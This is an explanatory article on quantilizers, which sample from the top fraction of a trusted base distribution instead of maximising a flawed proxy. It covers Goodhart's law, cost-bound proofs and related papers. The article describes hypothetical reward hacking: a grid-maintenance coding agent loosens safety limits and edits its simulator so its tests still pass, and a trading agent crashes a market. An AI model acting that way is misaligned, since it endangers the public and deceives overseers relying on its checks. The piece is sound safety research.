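# Quantilizers: choosing a good plan at random instead of the best one

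## Why maximising an imperfect goal goes wrong

A quantilizer is a rule by which an artificial agent picks at random from the high-scoring actions in a trusted set, whereas the standard textbook agent takes whichever action scores highest on its goal. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The argument for it is that the people who wrote the goal probably got it slightly wrong, and the best action by a slightly wrong goal can be far more dangerous than a pretty good one.

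### Expected utility, and whose utility it is

The usual model of an ideal agent maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *On expected utility, part 1* illustrates the rule with a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. If every life counts for one, the safe option has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, gambles, although it has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality,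 meaning that it covers how to pursue a given utility function and leaves open whether that function is the right one.

In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, Taylor gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The money it wins is its proxy utility, U. The true utility, V, covers everything its owners want, including money, a working market, staying out of prison, and many things nobody thought to list. The hidden cost of an action, c = U − V, is the amount by which the proxy overrates it.

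In a passage quoted by Taylor et al. (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. For the trading agent, market stability is such a variable. More careful owners would still face this problem. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can in practice translate a developer's whole intent into a formula, and that training adds further errors because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best model stops early.

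### Good on average, terrible at the top

Suppose, for example, a human trader might do one of four things on any given morning.

| Plan | Chance that the human picks it | Proxy utility U | True utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| Research companies and pick shares | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| Trade with borrowed money | 9.9% | 9 | 9 |
| Corner a market and set off a crash | 0.1% | 100 | −900 |

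The column of percentages is a probability distribution, which gives each plan's chance of being chosen and adds up to 100 per cent. Sampling from it means drawing one plan at random using those chances. The "top 10 per cent" by proxy utility means the highest-scoring plans whose percentages add up to 10. Here those are the crash and the borrowed money, which make up half the plans on the list, though the human would choose one of them only a tenth of the time.

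On ordinary mornings, the proxy is exactly right 999 times in 1,000, and the average hidden cost of a sampled plan is only 0.1% × 1,000 = 1. An auditor who checked a few hundred of these mornings would most likely find no error. A maximiser using the same proxy crashes the market every morning, at a hidden cost of 1,000 each time.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish several mechanisms behind it. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests, but selecting for height still helps. Extremal Goodhart is worse, because strong selection takes the agent outside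 the range where proxy and goal were correlated and into a region where they behave quite differently. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and note that weak optimisation may not reveal the problem.

Learned goals can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example involving a reward model, a network that learns to score a chatbot's answers. The training data happen to contain only cases where longer answers are better, so the model learns to score longer answers higher at any length. Choosing the answers with the highest scores then favours ones that are longer than is useful.

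How badly maximising a proxy goes wrong depends on how often the proxy has large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the true utility V and the error in the proxy U as random quantities, and examine V among actions with very high U. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge errors are extremely rare and Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than V's, huge errors are more common, and U and V become negatively correlated among the actions with the highest U.

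That analysis assumed that the error is independent of true utility, V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and works through a mild case and a harsh one. In the mild case, V and the error both follow bell curves, and V varies more than the error. Among actions whose U exceeds a threshold m, expected V then keeps growing in proportion to m. If V has a variance of 4 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, the factor is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so raising m by 10 raises expected V by about 8. In the harsh case, V cannot fall below zero, and the errors follow a power law and tend to be largest where V is smallest. Selecting on U now mostly selects for error, and expected V shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where b describes the shape of the error's tail. At b = 3, each tenfold rise in m eventually cuts expected V a hundredfold.

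Maximising an imperfect goal is sometimes fine, but it is hard to tell when. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict where it starts to go wrong without a mathematical description of the gap between U and V.

### When the result is a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when an imperfect objective makes a capable agent worse than useless. In their model, a designer gives the agent a proxy objective once, at the start. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them.

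Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running on a randomly initialised network, for example, falls over, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the best result of expertly optimising an arbitrary goal, unrelated to anything the designer wants. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They focus on settings where the ignorant agent does far better than the expert one, and define a catastrophe as any performance below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines.

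Their main theorem puts a floor under the amount of information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The floor is D/p. Here p is attainability: the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over environments and taken for the most attainable outcome there is. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case between two biased coins. One coin lands heads with probability t, the safety threshold. The other does so with probability s, roughly the true reward from optimising an arbitrary goal (its mean plus half its standard deviation). Then

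D = t log(t/s) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − s)).

D scales with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by p multiplies that by the number of safe outcomes the proxy has to get right. The proxy has to get more than one right because any one of them may be unreachable, and the agent will need fallbacks.

Marklund and colleagues use the running example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick beforehand. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that there might be millions or billions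 of fallback outcomes.

Much of the argument depends on those magnitudes, which do not follow from the theorem. If t = 0.5, s = 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the floor is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. The floor reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or any given outcome is astronomically hard to reach. That may be so if an outcome is a complete history of everything the agent will observe, but it is a judgement about the world.

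The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns how bad one blackout is learns nothing about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes fall into clusters that share a reward. The bound keeps its form, and they argue that it need not shrink much if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But this version still assumes that rewards are independent between clusters, and human preferences surely generalise better than that assumption allows.

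In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they name Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that weighs proxy reward against a penalty for straying from a starting distribution over the best uninformed policies. Provided that those policies sometimes differ in true value, for any budget of information, however small, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation with which the agent beats the uninformed baseline. This resembles quantilizing, which also ties the agent to a starting distribution. But Marklund and colleagues mention Taylor only in a list of work on limiting optimisation and do not analyse her rule. Their theorem also gives no method for finding the right strength.

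In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has passed an alignment check before deployment, meaning that its utility function differs from the human one on at most a fraction β of all states of the world. The agent's optimising power then grows without limit, until all the probability is on the states it rates highest. The researchers call the agent's utility function, the proxy, catastrophic if this drives true utility down to its lowest value, whatever the starting point and method of optimising.

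In a finite world of N states, none of which people regard as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check exactly when β is at least 1/N. One wrong state is enough if it is the worst state and the agent rates it best. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains at a junction with two switches. People value letting both trains run straight at 0.9, diverting one or the other at 0.7 or 0.4, and diverting both, which makes them collide, at 0. An agent that agrees about everything except the collision, which it rates at 1.0, is wrong about one state in four and will crash the trains. With ten switches, the check would have to detect an error in just one of 1,024 states.

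People are safer when they are easier to please. If they regard k of the N states as perfect (and their values are not just all-or-nothing), the proxy must be wrong about all k and one more before it becomes catastrophic, so β must reach (k + 1)/N. In a continuous world, however, no check of this kind is strict enough, because adding a thin enough spike to the true utility function at its lowest point gives a proxy that passes the check but is maximised by the worst state.

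A goal can also go wrong when it includes everything people care about but weighs those things differently. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but trades them off at a different rate. It may serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly unhappy customers. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible outcomes are bounded, some proxy of this type can reduce true utility to a given level if and only if at least one efficient outcome has true utility at or below that level.

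All of these are existence proofs. Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies can pass, but leave open how often training would produce one. They call the spike not particularly natural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned. Their theorems also concern the limit of unbounded optimisation, so they don't apply to an agent that stops well short of it. So they recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure and name quantilizers as the example, though they prove nothing about quantilizers. Their reason is that such systems could be easier to redirect once a mistake in the goal is discovered.

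### Settling for good enough

If maximising causes the problem, an obvious solution is to stop short of the maximum. In 1956 Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for searching only until you find something good enough. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested building AI systems this way.

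If the trading agent's threshold is 8, borrowing money passes with a score of 9, but so does the crash, with 100, and the agent could take either. The highest-scoring action meets any threshold that can be met, so a maximiser is also a satisficer. This rarely matters for people, because they usually start with familiar plans when looking for one that is good enough. A machine may search in a different order. Taylor et al. consider a system instructed to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would pass. They add that Bostrom acknowledges this flaw.

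Giving the agent a modest goal does not solve the problem either. *Soft optimizer* gives the example of a satisficing goal whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This goal does not make the agent's behaviour mild, because an agent that maximises expected utility will maximise the probability that at least one car is pink. Taylor et al. describe how a system told to make just 1,000 paperclips can end up spending all its resources on making sure of the number and checking that its sensors were not faulty.

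A utility threshold does not show which of the acceptable plans are normal. The human trader would corner the market one morning in a thousand, and neither the maximiser nor the satisficer uses that fact. The owners have a proxy that ranks most plans well and a few disastrously. They also have some knowledge of what people ordinarily do, and an agent that copied this would be mostly safe but no better than people. The problem is how an agent can use the proxy without relying on it completely.

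## How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 in the stock trader's place keeps only the top 10 per cent, which leaves crashing the market and trading with borrowed money. It picks between them at random, using the human's odds of 99 to 1 in favour of borrowed money. It therefore crashes the market one morning in 100, ten times as often as the human but far less often than the maximiser.

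### The exact rule

A q-quantilizer needs an estimate of each action's expected proxy utility, a base distribution γ, and a number q that is greater than 0 and at most 1. The base distribution assigns a probability γ(a) to each action a. MIRI suggests, for example, weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

The agent starts with the highest-scoring action and works down, giving each action its full probability under the base distribution until the total reaches q. If an action's full probability would take the total past q, that action gets only the amount needed to reach q. The remaining actions get zero. The agent then divides each amount by q so that the chances add up to 1.

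In symbols, let H(a) be the total base probability of all the actions that score higher than a. If no two actions have the same score, the chance P(a) that the agent chooses a is:

- γ(a)/q, if H(a) + γ(a) ≤ q (the action fits within the budget);
- (q − H(a))/q, if H(a) < q < H(a) + γ(a) (the action straddles the cut-off);
- 0, if H(a) ≥ q (the budget has already gone).

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an equivalent definition, in which the action straddling the cutoff gets the probability left over from the actions ranked above it.

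Here is the rule applied to five plans, A to E.

| Plan | Proxy score | Base probability γ (and q = 1) | Chance at q = 0.5 | Chance at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 8 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| E | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Mean proxy score** | | **3.52** | **5.04** | **7.20** |

The base probabilities of E, D, C and B add up to exactly 0.50, so at q = 0.5 the agent drops A and doubles the other probabilities. The mean score is then 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.08 × 8 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.04.

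At q = 0.1, E and D take up 0.05 of the 0.1 of base probability that the quantilizer keeps, so only 0.05 of C's 0.15 is included. The selection probabilities are therefore 0.05/0.1 = 0.50 for C, 0.04/0.1 = 0.40 for D and 0.01/0.1 = 0.10 for E, and the mean is 3.0 + 3.2 + 1.0 = 7.20.

The agent uses the proxy only to rank the plans, so once a plan is at the top of the list, inflating its score further doesn't make the agent more likely to choose it. If E scored ten million instead of 10, the agent would still choose it 10 per cent of the time. D would also remain four times as likely as E, as it was under γ, because the agent divides both probabilities by the same q.

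The quantilizer still makes E more likely than γ does. The probability ratio, which is an action's probability under the quantilizer divided by its probability under γ, can reach 1/q. At q = 0.1, D and E are both ten times as likely as under γ, which matters if most of E's score reflects hidden harm. C's ratio is only 3.3 because C straddles the cutoff, so only part of its probability under γ is included.

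A quantilizer needs a convention for actions with equal scores. Carey allows any order among them, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the probability at the cut-off among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose D and E both scored 8 and q were 0.02. Proportional sharing would give D 0.80 and E 0.20. If the agent put E first, each would get 0.50, and if it put D first, D would get all the probability. In all three cases the mean score is 8 and no action's probability exceeds 1/q = 50 times its base probability, so the convention doesn't affect the rule's basic properties, though it can matter a good deal if E is the harmful action.

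At q = 1 the budget covers every action, so the agent is an imitator that draws from γ unchanged. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent becomes a maximiser over the actions to which γ gives some probability. In the example this happens when q reaches 0.01, because the budget then covers only E, and making q smaller changes nothing. The quantilizer would never choose a sixth plan with a score of 1,000 and a base probability of zero, whatever the value of q, but an ordinary maximiser would.

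### Approximating the rule by sampling

The table was easy to fill in because there were only five plans, but nobody can list every possible business plan or computer program with its base probability. It may still be possible to sample actions from γ, for instance by running a model trained on human behaviour. The agent can then draw a large number N of actions, rank them by expected proxy utility, and pick one at random from the top qN.

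If the agent draws 100 times from the five plans and picks at random from the best ten draws, each plan's chance of being chosen is within half a percentage point of the exact figure for q = 0.1. With only ten draws, the top tenth is a single draw, so the agent takes the best one, a method known as best-of-N. This is less accurate, and the agent chooses B, which the exact rule excludes, about 11 per cent of the time. The mean score is about 6.78 instead of 7.20.

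A quantilizer has to draw at least 1/q actions, because otherwise the top fraction q of the sample would contain less than one action. A smaller q therefore takes more computation. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer has to generate and evaluate at least 1,000 actions for each one it takes, and with q = 0.000001, at least a million.

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that quantilizing probably can't compete with using the same computing power to train a bigger model for longer. One can measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the field. Taking the best tenth gives about 3.3 bits and takes at least ten draws, while taking the best millionth gives about 20 bits and takes at least a million. Each further bit doubles the minimum number of draws.

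An early commenter on Taylor's proposal had made a similar complaint, and a more basic one. No practical algorithm seemed to exist for small q, where the AI should search for a good plan instead of waiting for one to turn up. It was also unclear how to train such an agent, because training normally needs an objective to score the agent against, and this objective involves every possible hidden cost, which nobody can write down. The commenter suggested considering only cost functions that a machine could efficiently learn, and training the cost function and the quantilizer together.

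The reply was that sampling would work if q was not too low, and that otherwise a betting game might work. In the game, one system chooses actions. A second system sees an action that is equally likely to have come from the first system or from γ, and can bet that it came from the first. For q = 0.1, let a correct bet win 1 and a wrong one lose 10. Over 200 rounds, a maximiser would choose E all 100 times it acted, while γ would produce E about once, so betting whenever E appeared would make a profit of about 90. Against a 0.1-quantilizer, the agent would produce E about ten times and γ about once, so the same bets would break even. Betting on D would also break even, and betting on C would lose money. An agent trained to score as highly as possible while leaving no profitable bets should therefore end up as a quantilizer.

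The commenter agreed that this was the kind of thing they had in mind, but pointed out that it still covers only learnable costs. If the agent favours a dangerous type of plan that the bettor can't learn to recognise, the bettor can't profit from it and the training doesn't discourage it.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a related game at even odds. An evaluator tries to tell an AI's work from a human's, the AI tries to pass as the human, and the human does the task in whatever way the AI will find easiest to copy. Even odds push the AI towards plain imitation, since any action it takes more often than the human helps the evaluator identify it. Steeper odds leave a quantilizer room to improve on γ. The article also notes that the evaluator and the imitator have to stay roughly equal in ability, a practical difficulty familiar from other systems that pit two networks against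 each other.

Carey used a simpler method that does the selection before training. It ranks recorded human demonstrations by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a network to imitate them, so nothing has to be drawn and ranked when a decision is made. A reader of Jermyn's post similarly suggested training a student model on filtered data. Another reader noted that if the training data already have reward labels, one can ask the model for outputs of the kind that earned rewards in the top 5 per cent.

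These methods save computing time but need a lot of data. Carey had 380 recorded games of Video Pinball. The best tenth is 38 games and the best hundredth is about four, which is very little to learn from. Carey also points out that such an agent departs from the exact rule because it sees only samples from the base distribution and its network only approximates the behaviour it is copying. Guarantees proved for the exact rule may therefore not fully apply to the agent.

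*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems right for very small q, but it understates how practical quantilizers are when q is around 0.1, since drawing ten or a hundred samples from a model takes little compute and Carey has trained working examples.

### Rules that look similar

MIRI describes quantilizing as a way of formalising satisficing, but the two can choose differently. A satisficer with a threshold of 6 accepts C, D and E. It can take E every time, which is 100 times as often as γ would. If it drew among the three at γ's odds, it would choose C 75 per cent of the time, D 20 per cent and E 5 per cent, exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.2. But the match holds only for this threshold and this set of plans. With a threshold of 10, the same agent always takes E, because the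 threshold sets a minimum score and doesn't limit how much more often than γ the agent chooses a plan. A quantilizer does limit that ratio, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum score.

Papers don't always use separate names for quantilizers and satisficers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, studies agents that observe false rewards in some states of their environment. Its "quantilising agent" moves at random until it has visited every state, picks one uniformly from those whose observed reward is at least a fixed number δ, then goes there and stays. This agent is a satisficer that randomises. It is equivalent to a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states and whose q is the fraction of states that reach δ. When false rewards are rare enough, the agent's average reward comes close to the best possible.

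Another suggestion is to choose among the actions that score within n per cent of the best one. The agent is then less likely to choose a mediocre action, but it is more likely that every remaining action has a high hidden cost. With n = 20, only D and E remain of the five plans. If we add a plan F with a score of 100 and a base probability of one in a million, the cut-off rises to 80 and the agent always takes F, a million times as often as γ would. A 0.1-quantilizer would take F once in 100,000 decisions.

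The n per cent rule also depends on where the scale of scores begins. If 90 were added to the score of each of the original five plans, all of them would be within 10 per cent of the best score, although the plans themselves would be the same. The addition would not affect how a quantilizer chooses.

The rule makes more sense for a goal with a known maximum utility. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for making a paperclip and can get no more, and its designers have left it steel, equipment to melt and stretch the steel, and a pair of mechanical arms. Many ordinary plans should then score close to 1, so the range just below the maximum should include many safe plans. This depends on the designers being right that an easy, safe plan exists, which is plausible for a paperclip but much less so for a cure for cancer.

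Economists use "quantile maximisation" to mean something different. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies people who judge each gamble by one chosen quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median, and take the gamble that does best. Suppose gamble X pays 100 with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise nothing, and gamble Y pays 10 for certain. X has the higher mean, 40 against 10, but its median is 0, so someone who maximises the median takes Y. Someone who judges by the lowest quantile takes the gamble with the best worst case, and someone who judges by the highest takes the one with the best possible outcome.

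This rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it can handle careers or exam grades, where nobody knows how much better one outcome is than the next. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* applies the same idea to social planning, including the cost-effectiveness of health care. A quantilizer, by contrast, needs numerical utilities because it ranks actions by their mean utility. It would rank X above Y.

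Rostek's quantile is a point in the range of outcomes that a single action might have, whereas a quantilizer's is a share of the actions that γ might produce. Rostek's decision-maker has no base distribution over actions and is still a maximiser, choosing the action whose outcomes have the highest value at a given quantile. If each of the five plans were certain to deliver its score, every quantile of a plan's outcomes would equal that score, and this decision-maker would always choose E.

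## The limit on expected harm and its proof

The probability that a q-quantilizer takes any given action is at most 1/q times that action's probability under the base distribution. Taylor used only this fact to prove a limit on the agent's expected hidden harm. The limit holds however badly the designers specified the proxy.

### From probabilities to costs

In symbols, the cap on how often the agent takes an action a is

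P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost, c(a). The inequality survives because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all the actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times an imitator's. In MIRI's examples, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on γ, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

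Suppose plan E, the top scorer of the five plans A to E, does 100 units of hidden harm and the other four do none. The imitator picks E 1 per cent of the time, so its expected harm is 1. The 0.1-quantilizer picks E 10 per cent of the time, so its expected harm is 10, which is the limit. If C did the harm instead, the imitator's expected harm would be 15 and the quantilizer's 50, only 3.3 times as much. If A did it, the imitator's would be 50 and the quantilizer's zero. The quantilizer reaches the limit only when all the hidden harm comes from plans that it includes in full.

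The proof does not use the proxy. Even if the proxy gave more harmful plans higher scores, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm would be at most ten times the imitator's.

The proof works only if costs are never negative. Suppose A were 2 better than its score, a hidden cost of −2, while E kept its cost of 100. The average cost under γ would then be 0.5 × (−2) + 0.01 × 100 = 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops A and has an expected cost of 2, which is more than any multiple of zero.

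### Why no other rule earns more

Many other rules would also keep an agent close to γ, but Taylor proved that none offers the same protection as a quantilizer while scoring higher on the proxy. For a given q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all rules that keep the agent's expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function.

To see why, suppose a rule exceeds the ratio on one action. At q = 0.1 an agent may take E at most 10 per cent of the time, but this one takes it 30 per cent of the time. If E has a hidden cost of 100 and no other action has a hidden cost, γ's expected cost is 1 and the agent's is 30, which exceeds the permitted 10.

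The same argument works for any action a that γ sometimes takes. If a has a cost of 1/γ(a) and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is 1 under γ and P(a)/γ(a) for the agent, so the agent's expected cost is above 1/q whenever that ratio is. If the agent sometimes takes an action that γ never takes, its expected cost has no limit, because the cost of that action can be arbitrarily large without changing γ's expected cost. A rule that meets the demand must therefore satisfy P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.

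This argument rules out some designs that look sensible. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey considers agents that maximise a mixture of proxy utility and a term that depends on how likely an action is under γ. Such an agent still tends to settle on one action. If γ spreads its probability evenly over a million actions, an agent that always takes the same one makes it a million times as likely as it is under γ, and that action may carry all the hidden harm. Carey adds that schemes which alternate between imitating and optimising can have the same problem. A quantilizer avoids it by choosing at random.

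The remaining step is to get as much proxy utility as the caps allow. At q = 0.1 the cap is 0.10 for E and 0.40 for D. The caps for the other three plans are above 1, so they restrict nothing. An agent that chooses E with probability 0.05, D with 0.40 and C with 0.55 has a mean score of 7.0. E's cap allows another 0.05, and moving that much probability from C to E raises the mean by 0.05 × (10 − 6) = 0.2, to the quantilizer's 7.2. A move like this improves any rule that leaves a higher-scoring action below its cap while giving some probability to a lower-scoring one. Once the agent has filled the caps in order, starting with the highest-scoring action, no such move is left, and the agent is a quantilizer.

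The theorem is useful to designers who can specify a safe way of behaving but know nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative. In that case, each value of q gives the most proxy utility possible for a given limit on cost. Carey credits this point to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

### An adversary who picks the true goal

The cost bound compares the quantilizer with γ, but doesn't show whether the quantilizer's actions are worth taking. In January 2016 Taylor interpreted the same mathematics in a way that does show this, provided the designers know something about the proxy's accuracy. Suppose the proxy's error, |U − V|, is at most k on average under γ. Carey's intuition for this assumption is that a designer may forget to penalise some failures, but should not leave out the mistakes that people often make.

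The agent commits to a probability for each action. An adversary sees those probabilities, then picks the true utility V that makes the agent's expected true utility as low as possible while keeping the average error within k.

The adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its score, since that would spend the error allowance on helping the agent. So every error is a hidden cost. The most damaging way to spend the allowance is to put all of it on the action with the highest probability ratio. A cost of k/γ(a) on one action a uses up the allowance exactly. The agent incurs that cost with probability P(a), so its expected loss is k × P(a)/γ(a), or k times the ratio. A quantilizer's ratio is at most 1/q, so its expected true utility is at least

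E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is the quantilizer's own mean proxy score. Any other rule with a highest ratio of 1/q can lose just as much to the adversary, and its mean proxy score is no higher. The best reply to this adversary is therefore a quantilizer, for some value of q. If doing nothing is worth zero and no q gives a guaranteed value above zero, the agent should do nothing.

Alex Altair asks in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) why a quantilizer doesn't sample between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the action at the 99th. In the five-plan example, either change would lower the guaranteed value. If k = 1, q = 0.1 and the agent drops E, it fills the whole 0.1 with D and C, and its mean score falls from 7.20 to 6.80. The adversary then moves the hidden cost to D, where the limit allows a cost of 25. The agent takes D 40 per cent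 of the time, so it still loses 10 on average, and its guaranteed value falls from −2.80 to −3.20. Always taking D would lower the guaranteed value to 8 − 25 = −17.

This changes if the designers know where the errors are. If the whole cost is on E, the trimmed agent gets its full 6.80. A reply to Altair notes that cutting off the top can be the best policy under a different assumption, that the proxy gets worse faster. Designers who knew the exact distributions of V and of the error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile. But the calculated percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, particularly V's.

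No real adversary chooses the true goals, so assuming one needs a justification. One justification in the same reply is that an agent searching for high U is searching for true utility plus error, and that a worst-case error is a simple way to model this. The respondent isn't very happy with this justification, and says that taking the 99th-percentile action intuitively ought to be fine under slightly different assumptions. That complaint seems fair, because the adversary represents the designers' ignorance, and they are rarely as ignorant as the theorem assumes.

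A different measure of the proxy's quality gives the adversary different options. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the adversary pick any true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy, which plays the part of γ. They also fix the true reward's mean and standard deviation under that policy. The adversary can no longer put an enormous cost on one rare action, because that would change the standard deviation. The agent's guaranteed gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

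r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the number of standard deviations by which the agent's mean proxy score exceeds the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average under γ of the squared probability ratio, minus 1. The penalty therefore depends on all the ratios, whereas Taylor's depends only on the largest.

For the five plans with r = 0.9, the formula gives a guaranteed gain of about 0.50 at q = 0.5 and 1.24 at q = 0.1, and a loss of 0.88 for always taking E. But q = 0.1 looks like a good choice only because the assumption excludes the disaster in the running example. If E has a hidden harm of 100, the correlation between U and V under γ is about −0.18, even though the proxy is exactly right 99 per cent of the time. Designers who rely on a high correlation therefore assume that no such plan exists.

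The best rule under this assumption also differs from a quantilizer. For a single decision, maximising the formula gives each action a ratio that is zero up to a cut-off proxy score and rises linearly above it. Raising an action's score can then raise its probability even if its rank stays the same, which doesn't happen with a quantilizer. Liu and colleagues trained agents on their version of the problem in five simulated environments, and these agents had better worst-case returns than those trained by an earlier method, which relies on one fixed proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. Both approaches are weak where the reference policy never goes, because the adversary can make the true reward there arbitrarily bad.

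### Choosing q

Because E has a hidden harm of 100, the average error under γ is k = 0.01 × 100 = 1. The expected results for the five plans are as follows.

| Agent | Proxy utility | Hidden cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 3.52 | 1 | 2.52 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 5.04 | 2 | 3.04 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 7.20 | 10 | −2.80 |
| Maximiser | 10 | 100 | −90 |

These are also the guaranteed values, because the adversary can do no worse than put all the harm on E. The maximiser behaves like a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 is worth doing, because it adds 1.52 to the mean score and 1 to the harm. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds 2.16 to the score but 8 to the harm.

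The best q in this case is 0.5. As q grows, the agent mixes in more of the next plan down the list, and the guaranteed value moves towards that plan's score. Increasing q therefore helps as long as the next plan scores higher than the current guaranteed value. At q = 0.2 the agent has included E, D and C, and its guaranteed value is 6.6 − 5 = 1.6. B scores 4, so the agent should include all of it, which raises the value to 3.04. A scores only 2, so the agent should stop at q = 0.5.

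In the earlier stock-trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer crashes the market a hundred times less often than a maximiser, but it still does worse than the human it draws on. Its true utility averages −0.09, while the human's averages 4.19. The best setting, q = 0.4, also allows picking shares, and averages only 4.48.

Carey describes in general terms when an agent should imitate γ, maximise or quantilize. If every action has the same proxy score, imitation is best, because departing from γ risks harm without improving the score. If k is zero, the agent can safely maximise among the actions that γ sometimes takes. Between these extremes, quantilizing is best if some group of actions is fairly common under γ and scores much better than γ's average.

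When there is a continuous range of actions, the guaranteed value falls without limit as q approaches zero, for any k above zero, unless the mean proxy score under γ is infinite. The guaranteed value is (q × E[U] − k)/q. The term q × E[U] is what the top fraction q contributes to γ's mean score. It shrinks to zero with q while k stays the same, so the numerator approaches −k as the denominator approaches zero. Unlike the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues, Taylor's formula lets designers calculate the best intermediate q if they know k.

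How much this matters is clear from varying k for the same five plans.

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 (always E) | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 4 | none (do nothing) | 0 |

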